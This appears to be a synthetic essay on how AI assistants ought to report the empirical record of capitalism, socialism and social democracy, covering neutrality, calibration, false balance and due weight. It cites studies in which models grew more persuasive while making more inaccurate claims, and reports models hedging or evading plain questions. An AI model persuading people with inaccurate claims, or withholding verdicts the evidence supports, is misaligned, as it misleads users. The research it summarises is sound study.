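# How an AI assistant should report the empirical record of contested economic ideologies

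## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, including questions about the merits of rival economic systems and policies. Developers want an assistant to treat opposing political views fairly and to tell users what the evidence supports. An assistant can usually do both, but the two aims conflict when the evidence on a disputed question favours one side.

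A user might reasonably ask an assistant, "Make me a table scoring capitalism, socialism and social democracy on their record." The result would be a scoreboard, meaning a table or index that rates ideologies, systems or countries on several criteria and encourages readers to look for an overall winner. One cell might read "Capitalism, prosperity: 8 out of 10". That 8 depends on a definition, several policy claims, a system claim and a value judgement, and the kind of evidence that bears on one of them may not bear on another.

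### What goes into one cell

Judging capitalism's record requires deciding which countries count as capitalist, and in which years. The United States counts by any definition. Denmark has private firms, a stock market and a large welfare state, so it could count as capitalist, social democratic or both. China is harder to classify. A communist party has governed it since 1949, but after the reforms that began in 1978, private firms grew to produce more than half of its output, and hundreds of millions of people there left extreme poverty. Socialism has one of the best records against poverty in history if China counts as socialist, but capitalism gets the credit if China's growth is attributed to markets. Similarly, a critic of capitalism will want to include colonial rule in British India in its record, and a defender will not. These choices change how each system's record looks even when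 everyone agrees on the facts about China and India.

A policy claim is about the effect of one measure on one outcome in a stated setting. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) break such claims into a treatment, an outcome, a description of the context, and a sign, which can be positive, negative, insignificant or mixed. Their example is a rise in the minimum wage. People with a market-oriented view, who expect better results from markets with limited government, predict less hiring because labour costs more. People with an intervention-oriented view, who expect better results from government action to correct markets, predict that employment will hold up, because workers spend more or because employers and workers find each other more easily. Both kinds of effect can occur at once, and the two sides disagree about which is larger. Data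 can help answer that if the claim specifies its setting, because a modest minimum wage in a booming city and a high one in a depressed region may well have effects of different sign.

A system claim is much broader than a policy claim, because it holds that a whole economic order caused an outcome such as growth or famine. One example is the claim that socialism caused the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people. Anyone defending the claim has to show first that collective farming and the state's seizure of grain caused the deaths, for which there is a great deal of evidence. They also have to show that those measures belong to socialism as such, rather than to one-party dictatorship or to Mao Zedong in particular, and say what would have happened in the same country in the same years under another order. The claim that capitalism caused the Irish famine of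 the 1840s needs the same steps, and there the effects of potato blight, colonial rule and a government reluctant to interfere with the grain trade are hard to separate. Nobody can rerun either history under a different system, and countries with different economic systems also differ in their starting wealth, their wars and their form of government, so the evidence for a system claim is usually thinner than the evidence for the policy claims inside it.

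Choosing "prosperity" as a row is a value judgement, since somebody else might have preferred security, equality or political liberty. If the table has a bottom line, deciding how much each row counts towards it is a value judgement too. Values also enter through the choice of welfare measure, a number meant to show how well people live, such as GDP per head, a poverty rate or the Human Development Index (a United Nations index that combines income with health and education). GDP per head is the same whether a few people receive most of the income or everyone receives an equal share, so a person who cares chiefly about the poor has reason to want another measure. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives "do you favor carbon taxes?" as an example of a question that depends on values and "is climate change occurring?" as an example of one that doesn't.

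The wording of the request does little to help the assistant tell these things apart. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which reports neutrality standards drawn up by senior experts, gives a separate standard for each of five kinds of prompt: purely factual questions, directed prompts to argue a position, loaded prompts that contain a false premise or a slur, normative "should" questions, and open-ended questions. If the user had asked for the best case that socialism has the better record, these standards would count a one-sided essay as neutral and a refusal as a failure. The request for a table fits no single category, because it is phrased as a request for facts but the table's total would answer a "should" question that the user never explicitly asked.

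### Ideologies and schools

An economic ideology combines claims about how economies work with values about how people should run them. Classical liberalism places a high value on individual liberty and claims that free exchange coordinates production better than officials can. Socialism places a high value on equality and common control, and makes claims about exploitation and crisis under private ownership. Because each ideology combines claims and values, people tend to hear an attack on its claims as an attack on its values, and vice versa.

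A school of thought is a tradition within economics with its own theories and methods, such as Keynesian, Austrian or Marxian economics. Keynesian economists hold that an economy can stay in a slump because households and firms spend too little, and that government can make up the shortfall. A conservative and a social democrat can both accept this but differ in ideology, so the conservative might want government to cut taxes and the social democrat might want it to build railways. The labels "market-oriented" and "intervention-oriented" are looser than "school of thought" or "ideology", and most people they describe take a market economy for granted. A finding about the minimum wage is therefore rather weak evidence in the debate between capitalism and socialism.

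Ideologies and schools both have mixed records, so "the evidence favours school X" means nothing until someone names the question. The choice of question can make the same school look wise or foolish. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, the best-known Austrian economists, argued between the 1920s and the 1940s that central planners would lack the information that market prices carry, and the chronic shortages of Soviet-type economies fit that argument well. After the financial crisis of 2008, several economists in the same tradition warned that the Federal Reserve's creation of money would soon bring high inflation to the United States, but this did not happen for more than a decade. Marx expected capitalism to suffer recurrent crises, and it has. Many of his followers also expected industrial workers to grow steadily poorer, but their wages rose a great deal over the next century.

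### Fair treatment and honest confidence

Even-handedness means treating opposing views with the same depth, engagement, respect and standard of evidence. An assistant fails at this, whatever it concludes, if it demands a careful comparison of cities before crediting privatisation with cheaper water but credits public ownership with the same result on the basis of one anecdote. An even-handed assistant can still conclude that the evidence favours one view.

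Stray and colleagues use a different idea, political neutrality, which they define by how the audience reacts. A neutral answer wins as much approval as possible from the groups on each side while keeping approval equal between them. They apply this only to values-driven questions. The restriction matters because a true answer to a factual question may please one side far more than the other, and an assistant that aimed for equal approval would have a reason to make that answer vague.

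Calibration means stating confidence that matches how often claims of that kind prove true. If an assistant calls a hundred economic claims "very likely", meaning a 90% chance, about ninety should prove true. Developers ask for something close to this in their specifications, the published documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, the specification for Anthropic's Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith want the model's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning even when official bodies take a different view.

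False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence favours one. For example, "Some economists blame Zimbabwe's hyperinflation on the printing of money, while others disagree" misinforms readers by implying a dispute where hardly any exists. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a related fault, "verdict avoidance", in which a long answer lists facts about both sides and ends with an empty line such as "X remains a significant debate". Every statement in such an answer may be true, but the reader still doesn't learn what the facts show overall. Calibration also rules out the opposite error, giving a flat verdict on a question where good studies disagree.

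### Two awkward findings

Most economists who have studied rent control conclude that it reduces the number of homes to let, because some owners sell, convert or neglect their flats, though tenants who already have a controlled flat do pay less. This is awkward for the left, because campaigners for tenants often argue that a ceiling on rents makes a city cheaper to live in without reducing supply. An assistant that gives campaigners and landlords a paragraph each, with equal confidence, offends nobody but leaves the user with a wrong idea of the research. If it reports the finding on supply plainly, a user who is fighting an eviction may well think that it has taken the landlord's side.

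A comparable case on the right is the claim that income tax cuts pay for themselves by producing enough growth to replace the lost revenue. Economists of very different politics, including former advisers to Republican presidents, have concluded that at tax rates like those in the United States, the extra growth recovers only part of that revenue. In this case, supporters of tax cuts benefit from a "supporters say, critics say" answer and may see a plain one as partisan. An assistant that was blunt about rent control but evasive about tax cuts, or the reverse, would not be even-handed, even if each answer looked acceptable by itself.

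Neither finding is enough to decide the policy. One voter may accept fewer rented homes so that old tenants can stay in their neighbourhood, and another may want a smaller state badly enough to put up with a deficit for some years. An assistant that moves from the finding to a recommendation adds a value judgement of its own. But if it leaves the finding out to avoid seeming to recommend anything, it withholds a fact that both voters could use.

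### Why an assistant is not a columnist

A newspaper columnist could fill in the table however she liked, because her readers know her politics and can easily find a rival columnist. Some chatbots have the same freedom. The World Socialist Web Site's *Socialism AI* advertises answers "from a socialist perspective", so its users should expect its table to reflect that perspective.

A teacher's position is closer to a general assistant's, since her pupils come from all sorts of families and she owes each of them a fair hearing. But she has them for a year, and they have other teachers too. She can argue one side on Monday and the other on Thursday, and she will find out from their essays who misunderstood.

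A general assistant often has only one reply in which to answer, and it gives much the same reply to everyone. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), OpenAI put ChatGPT's active users at 1.2 billion and says they increasingly turn to it for fresh information. Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining a thousand users who all send the same message, and conclude that a model's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The thousand people who ask for the table might include a student, a union organiser, a fund manager looking for evidence to win an argument, and a woman who grew up in Ceaușescu's Romania and has her own views about the socialism column, and the assistant usually cannot tell which of them is asking.

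A slant does more harm when an assistant has this many users. One kind of slant is called directional error, a tendency to be wrong more often in favour of one side than the other. For example, an assistant has a directional error if it misjudges 30 of 100 policy claims and 25 of those mistakes favour government action. If its mistakes were split evenly, it would be just as inaccurate but would not push its users towards one side. A columnist with the same habit misleads only her own readers, and other columnists can correct her. Evasion also does more harm at this scale, because if the assistant never says which side the evidence supports, a very large number of people miss something they could have learned.

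Users may also misjudge what they are reading, because a table from an assistant lacks the byline and reputation that a column carries. Lee and colleagues point out that users may mistake a model's prediction about cause and effect for a summary of the empirical evidence, even when the prediction partly reflects a prior that the model absorbed in training. Governments have also begun to take an interest. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for all government contractors, while how to define neutrality for an AI model remained unsettled.

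### Four positions

There are four main positions on how the assistant should answer the user who wants the table. The first, balance with restraint, is that it should set out the best case for each system, keep the facts accurate and leave the scoring to the user. The second, reporting where the evidence points, is that it should say which way the evidence runs on each empirical question in the table, and how strongly, whichever side that favors. The third, pluralism about who judges the evidence, is that the assistant should not present any single reading of the record as its own, but should show how different schools and institutions assess the same facts and attribute each assessment. The fourth, stating the value criterion first, is that it should settle or declare what counts as a good outcome before it scores anything, and then make clear how its answer depends on that choice.

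## The case for balance and restraint

An assistant that practises balance with restraint would keep the table's columns for capitalism, socialism and social democracy, and fill the rows with dated figures and the best argument that each system's supporters draw from them. It would leave out the marks out of ten and the total, and explain that the total depends on how much the user values growth, equality or liberty. If the user then supplied those weights, the assistant could calculate the total.

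The assistant must also describe each ideology in terms that its supporters would accept.

### Passing for a Marxist and for a libertarian

The usual standard for a fair description is the ideological Turing test, which the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed in a June 2011 Econlib blog post, since republished on Bet On It as *The Ideological Turing Test*. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Caplan was answering Paul Krugman, who had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. To test this, Caplan proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that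 he would fool more voters.

To pass for a Marxist, an assistant would have to explain exploitation without relying on cruel bosses or low pay. In Marx's account, an employer can pay the full market price for a day's labour and still exploit the worker, because the worker produces more than the wage will buy and the owner keeps the difference. The worker accepts because she owns nothing else she could live on. The assistant would also have to credit capitalism with an enormous growth in productive power, as the *Communist Manifesto* does, and know that Marxists disagree about the Soviet Union, which some defend and others call state capitalism. It could not claim that Marxists want everyone to earn the same, an idea Marx himself rejected.

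If someone pretending to be a libertarian praised big business, real libertarians would notice. Libertarians generally oppose bank rescues, tariffs and farm subsidies, and many see these as favours that firms extract from the state. They differ over why markets matter. Robert Nozick argued that a distribution of wealth is just if people came by their holdings justly, however unequal it is, while Milton Friedman defended markets largely by their results. Some libertarians want a small state and others want none. Many would deny that the 2008 crash counts against free markets, because a central bank had set interest rates and the government backed the mortgage lenders.

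Both audiences would probably object to the table too. The Marxist would say a row for GDP per head leaves out who controls the work, and the libertarian would say a row for liberty treats a right as one benefit to trade against others. An assistant that filled in the table without mentioning these objections would describe neither ideology very well.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into an experiment. They asked 600 people in Britain to give three reasons for their own position on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism and three that an opponent might give. People who held each position then rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if raters agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 71% of imitations passed on veganism, about 65% on Brexit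 and 54% on vaccines. When the researchers instead counted only how often raters agreed with the imitations, vegans seemed to be poor mimics, with 32% passing, but the non-vegans who rated them were also lukewarm about other non-vegans' reasons for eating meat. A fair test of how well an assistant argues for Marxism would therefore need Marxists to rate genuine Marxist arguments as well as the assistant's.

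In an American version, Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 746 readers earned bonuses for telling real partisan statements from fakes, and writers from both parties could fool them. If ordinary people can do this, it is reasonable to expect it of an assistant. Caplan went further and called the ability a symptom of "objectivity and wisdom". But a person can pass for a believer in a flat earth, so passing is evidence that someone understands a view, not evidence that the view is true.

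### Independence and reticence

The argument for withholding the verdict starts with the user's independence. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model fails to respect that independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments. The November post includes some of the character traits on which Anthropic has trained its models since early 2024. One has the model answer so that someone "could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another, on subjects such as abortion and immigration, includes the line "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) similarly says that objectivity is ChatGPT's default because people should make up their own minds.

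Someone who has worked out how much she values equality can defend her view of socialism and revise it later, which she couldn't do if she had just copied a total from a table. Critics can fairly reply that an adult who asks for an opinion can cope with hearing one, and that refusing is a little condescending. Offering to apply the user's own weights meets much of that objection. But the argument for restraint covers only values. An assistant should still report what rent control does to the supply of flats, because having to guess at the facts doesn't make anyone more independent.

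Several professions already work under a similar rule. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) mentions the media, higher education and government as fields where neutrality serves the public. In 1967 the Kalven Committee advised the University of Chicago to take no collective position on most political questions, so that its professors would feel free to take their own. That precedent fits an assistant only loosely, because an assistant has no professors to speak up when it stays silent. A doctor is a better comparison, because she keeps her politics private so that patients of every party can be frank with her, but still tells them what their scans show.

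### Few models and many users

Slanted newspapers partly cancel out when readers have a choice of slants, but a handful of assistants may not if they lean the same way. Stray and colleagues found that people on the liberal side of American issues approved of the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than people on the conservative side did, for each model. GPT had the widest gap, with approval of 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side on a scale from 0 to 1. Only Grok was close to even. How much this matters depends on how much a conversation with an assistant can change people's views, and there has been good evidence on that since 2025.

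*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models that the researchers had told to argue for it, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Across the conditions, the models raised agreement by about 9 points relative to a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, depending on the model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

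The researchers also tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were rated accurate, but one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to give more information. They estimated that a model with every persuasive feature would move people who had disagreed by about 26 points, and that roughly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since one model became no more persuasive when the team told it to fabricate. David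 Rand, a senior author, suspects that models pressed for more facts run out of true ones.

Lin and colleagues reported similar experiments in *Nature*, in which chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of earlier television-style advertising. A pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points the other way. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Models were much less persuasive when they could not use facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025) add in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect lasted a month. They also report that the chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, although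 the researchers had told them all to stick to facts.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted participants' views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants could hardly detect errors, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

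These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the participants were paid to sit through a conversation and the models were instructed to persuade, unlike an assistant filling in a table. However, Stray and colleagues cite earlier work in which talking to a model changed attitudes without such instructions. An effect that mostly fades within a year may also add up for people who consult the same assistant every day. The 2026 team also warn that the companies that supply the models could gain influence, since they decide which positions their models will argue for.

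If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, as the findings on factual density suggest, an assistant that lists nine facts for markets and three for planning has taken a side, even if it then invites the user to decide. Withholding a verdict would remove only the most visible part of its influence, so the assistant needs to select facts at least as carefully as it would reach a verdict.

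### A fallible judge

A verdict also deserves less weight if it changes with the wording of the question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports a test of ten models on pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, much as "estate tax" differs from "death tax". Changing the terms reversed the side that the models supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed models. Building a political premise into the question moved answers further, by 1.14 points on a five-point scale. A user who writes about "wage slavery" and one who writes about "free enterprise" might therefore get different scores for capitalism, and each would take their score as a judgement of the evidence.

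Developers can also make more persistent errors. Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, the standard one of its day, suggested in 1961 that Soviet output might overtake America's before the end of the century, and later editions kept postponing the date. An assistant trained on the best economics of 1961 would have rated socialism well on growth. Developers also have an interest in this question because they are private companies that have raised enormous sums from investors. A socialist has some reason to distrust a table from such a company that shows capitalism performing better.

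The risk of error is a weaker reason for a model to stay silent than it may seem. A model that misjudges the evidence will also misjudge which arguments to include, and users may find that harder to see. A forecast with an honest margin of error would have served Samuelson's readers best. When a model could be wrong about facts, it should match its confidence to the evidence. The case for withholding a score is stronger when the score would depend on the model's own values, because later evidence could not expose a mistake in them.

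### Trust on both sides

People appear to approve of balanced answers almost as much as answers that favor their own side. Stray and colleagues showed people answers that argued for their own side, for the other side, or for both, with a short paragraph for each. The balanced answers had approval scores of 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, less than 10% below the score each group gave to answers on its own side. Fairness ratings fell by at most 2%. Approval fell more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police budgets, apparently because some people disliked seeing the other side included at all.

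Trust also affects whether people accept corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, among them that rent control improves affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each of the 2,144 participants talked to GPT-4.1 about one of these beliefs that they held, and the model was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Their agreement with the belief fell by 1.2 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Some participants first read a warning that the model was biased against their own party, and the strongest version of the warning made the drop in agreement 28% smaller. Participants who were warned also wrote more and argued more with the model.

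An assistant with a partisan reputation would thus be less able to inform the people who most disagree with it, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to avoid needless verdicts on capitalism. But the researchers changed what participants had heard about the model, not how it behaved. Nobody has shown that a restrained assistant would escape the partisan label, and politicians may well apply it anyway. Most of the correction's effect also survived even the strongest warning, so an assistant too restrained to correct people could lose much of its power to inform them.

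### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no assistant can be fully neutral. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate position is still a position. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, and declining to act favours whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from text and ratings that carry people's biases, and their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

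The point about the stronger side matters most for economic systems. A user in London who reads three evenly matched columns still lives under capitalism, and a Marxist can say that an assistant that declined to judge helped preserve the existing system. Budarick makes a related criticism of journalism in *There is no such thing as impartiality*. He thinks journalism's belief in impartiality justifies the prejudices that people hope to avoid.

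Fisher and colleagues nevertheless want developers to try to approximate neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to approach it. An assistant could refuse to produce the table, or avoid the question by explaining what the word "socialism" means. It could present every reasonable view, or give a slanted answer and label the slant. A developer could make the assistant treat all users alike, have it mirror each user's politics, or publish its known biases. A society could also rely on many assistants with different slants. Refusing favours no side but gives the user no information. Presenting every reasonable view is far more informative, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answer can become very long. Mirroring would give a socialist a table that favours socialism, which fits badly with the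 aim of helping people think for themselves.

The argument that neutrality is impossible refutes an assistant's claim to have no standpoint. It is a much weaker objection to restraint, because a slightly biased table is still better than a heavily biased one. The assistant should, however, be open about the choices that remain, such as counting China as socialist or starting the record in 1950.

### Opinions and findings

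A more practical worry is that restraint misleads people about facts. Experiments on false balance give this some support. Fisher and colleagues warn of the same problem, which they call "both-sidesism", and some of Stray's participants complained of it in balanced answers. Rand also told Waldron that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

The habit can also spread to questions that do not call for it. Fisher and colleagues asked several models questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted plain answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17% of the time. GPT-4o labeled the responses and agreed with human checkers only about three times in four, so the figures are rough, but they are still far from what the researchers wanted.

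Defenders of restraint reply that an assistant can withhold its opinion without withholding findings. It can decline to say whether a city should adopt rent control and still report the evidence on how it affects the supply of homes. A useful check is to imagine a second user who has seen the same evidence but holds opposite values. A sentence that would have to change for that user, such as "capitalism, 8 out of 10", contains an opinion. The finding about supply would stay the same.

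Anthropic's own guidance is compatible with this. It calls for factual accuracy on every topic, and for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. One of the published traits is in slight tension with this, since it has the model believe that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A model could take that line as a reason not to correct a user who says that tax cuts always pay for themselves, though the user should be told that the evidence is against it. The same trait also tells the model to present objective data, so the better reading is that it should give the evidence without lecturing.

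Claims about the effects of an economic system are harder to classify as findings or opinions. "Central planning caused the chronic shortages in the Soviet Union" is a finding, because a socialist and a libertarian who had read the same economic history could both accept it and still disagree about whether full employment was worth the shortages. But it sounds like a political opinion, so a cautious assistant may treat it as one. An assistant that withholds statements because they sound controversial will withhold many findings along with its opinions.

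## The case for saying where the evidence points

An assistant that reports where the evidence points would take the user's table one question at a time. It would say there is strong evidence that Soviet-type economies had chronic shortages of consumer goods. On whether a large welfare state slows growth, it might say that studies have reached different conclusions and that comparing two dozen rich countries is unlikely to settle the question. Like a restrained assistant, it would report individual findings without adding them up into an overall verdict. The two positions differ over what to do when a finding plainly helps one side. Supporters of reporting where the evidence points want the assistant to say which side the finding helps and how confident it is, even if the user hoped neither side would come out ahead.

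### Why a vague answer can mislead

Reading the research on rent control would take a user weeks, and she asked an assistant partly to avoid that. She wants to know where the evidence points, just as a house buyer who hires a surveyor wants to know whether the roof will last. The buyer would be annoyed to get an optimist's view and a pessimist's view with no judgment between them. If the surveyor is unsure, the buyer wants to know how unsure he is.

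Developers accept much of this argument. Askell and Carlsmith call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and count them as a breach of honesty. They give the model only a weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger duty not to deceive. But their idea of deception includes selective emphasis and true statements that leave a false impression, so two evenly matched paragraphs on rent control could breach the stronger duty as well. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar rule against "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes.

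One of OpenAI's own sample answers, on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, shows how hard this is in practice. The approved answer has a paragraph for and a paragraph against. Declining to settle a "should" question is reasonable. But the answer includes a warning that higher taxes could discourage investment and gives no indication of whether the effect is likely to be large or small, so a reader can't weigh that loss against the revenue.

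Accurate figures can still mislead. In Mainly Macro's *Fiscal reporting at the BBC* (2023), the economist Simon Wren-Lewis discusses a BBC chart of British government debt. The chart used official data but showed the debt in pounds rather than as a share of GDP, which made the rise look frightening. The same debt looks much less alarming when it is measured against GDP and the chart goes back to the 1940s. An assistant that gave a user a table of correct figures without interpreting them could easily mislead her in the same way.

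### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, measures the penalty for vagueness. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the claim is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is false.

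Suppose an assistant faces many claims of a kind that prove true 90% of the time, and its score on each is the squared gap between the probability it states and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. If it says 90% each time, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If it says 50% to look balanced, it always scores 0.25. If claims prove true with frequency *q* and the assistant says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the claims themselves, which the assistant can't remove. The second is the penalty for misstating that uncertainty, and it is zero only when the assistant states the probability it should believe, *q*.

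| Stated probability | Claims true 90% of the time | Claims true 60% of the time | Claims true 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Saying 50% is the best answer only when the evidence is evenly balanced. When the evidence makes a claim 90% likely, saying "certainly" is a much smaller error than saying 50%. But when it makes a claim 60% likely, saying 90% is a larger error than saying 50%.

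The score also penalizes uninformative answers, which can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose that, of 100 claims, 50 are of a kind that proves true 90% of the time and 50 are of a kind that proves true 10% of the time. About half of the claims will be true, so an assistant that gives every claim a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless for telling likely claims from unlikely ones. It scores 0.25, while an assistant that gives the first group 90% and the second 10% scores 0.09.

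Economic claims are harder to score than rain forecasts, since there is no set date on which the effect of a tax cut becomes known. But researchers can ask people to predict the result of an experiment before it is run. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had 208 academic experts forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort at a task. The experts' average forecast was quite accurate, and it beat 96% of the individual forecasts. This is a reason for an assistant to base its estimate on pooled judgement instead of quoting one economist from each camp, though predicting effort in a short experiment is much easier than predicting how a policy will affect a country.

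### Due weight and equal space

Due weight means giving each view space in an answer in proportion to its support. Wikipedia's editors apply this rule to every article, giving most of the space to a widely held view, less to a significant minority view, and usually none to a view that hardly anyone holds. British broadcasters, including the BBC, follow a related rule. Ofcom's *Broadcasting Code* (2019) requires due impartiality, which does not mean dividing time equally, but on major controversies broadcasters must give due weight to "an appropriately wide range of significant views".

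Suppose 95 of 100 specialists accept a claim and five reject it. If a 200-word answer gives each side 100 words, most readers will assume the specialists are divided. If the space is strictly proportional, the dissenters get ten words, which is too few to explain anything. In practice, due weight means explaining the majority view properly, giving the dissent a sentence or two, and telling the reader how few specialists hold it.

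The rule doesn't specify whose support counts. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, polls put the two sides nearly level, while academic economists overwhelmingly expected leaving to make the country poorer. Wren-Lewis complains that the BBC gave both sides equal airtime on the economic consequences and mostly ignored the economists. Whether equal airtime was due weight or false balance depends on whether support is measured among voters or among economists.

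Philip Collins considers the same conflict in The New World's *Is impartiality possible?*. Climate change denial is common among American Republicans and almost unknown among climate scientists, so a journalist has to choose which group's balance of opinion to reflect. Collins thinks the journalist should report what the evidence supports. Wren-Lewis fears that impartiality leads journalists to do the opposite, because it makes truth secondary to what people think. According to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, the BBC has since made impartiality its first editorial priority.

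Wikipedia weighs views by their support in reliable published sources, not among the public or its own editors. People can still disagree about which sources are reliable. Marxian economists publish largely in their own journals, so a count of the leading economics journals would give them almost no weight, while one that included history and sociology would give them more. Even the word "economists" is ambiguous. Wren-Lewis, a prominent critic of Britain's spending cuts after 2010, says most academic economists opposed them throughout, and thinks economists at City firms had a good deal of influence on what journalists reported.

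OpenAI asks its models to allocate attention according to both "acceptance and evidential support", which usually but not always agree. A claim that 95% of specialists accept does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being true, because if they all rely on the same flawed data, they will all be wrong. An assistant reporting the evidence should treat expert agreement as a strong clue and be slow to overrule it, but should also check what the agreement is based on.

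### What a comment from each side does to readers

In 2014 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, advised journalists at the corporation to establish where scientists agreed and make that clear to audiences. This advice assumes that people who hear both sides will use information about agreement to judge between them. Koehler (2016) tested that assumption in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, using votes from a University of Chicago panel of leading American economists.

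Of the four statements he chose, the panel largely agreed on two: 93% accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than measures such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 86% accepted that consumers gain when taxis can charge more at busy times. The panel was divided on the other two. When asked whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. On the fourth statement, 40% accepted that automation was to blame for stagnant wages.

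Each of the 393 Americans in the analysis saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. A control group saw only this. The others also read two real comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and Koehler told them he had chosen the comments this way. Everyone then rated how much the economists agreed with each other, estimated the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement.

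People who read the comments saw clearly less agreement among economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares, but the comments made little difference on the two divided questions. Readers of the comments also distinguished less sharply between questions on which economists agreed enough to guide government policy and questions on which they did not. All of these readers had the exact percentages on the same screen, and showing the percentages before or after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement. The effect of the comments was modest, and it was not statistically significant for the prediction about 20 more economists taken alone.

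Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants who read the best and worst review of each film were worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in two experiments and about 0.6 in the third, where participants had to rate each review and so could not skip it. Someone reading an assistant's answer probably pays more attention to the arguments than to a percentage, which suggests the effect could be larger outside the laboratory.

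Koehler suggests that readers may forget a dissenter was chosen for dissenting, may picture two camps and move towards the midpoint between them, or may become less certain in general when they see any conflict. He could not tell from his data which of these explanations applied. He also measured what people thought the experts believed, not people's own beliefs, and he used questions on which few people have strong feelings. Readers who already have a firm view of capitalism may react differently.

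An assistant can also misreport dissent. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares wrote in his comment, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." He objected that the statement had confused efficiency with welfare, so it would be wrong to summarise him as an opponent of higher fares at busy times.

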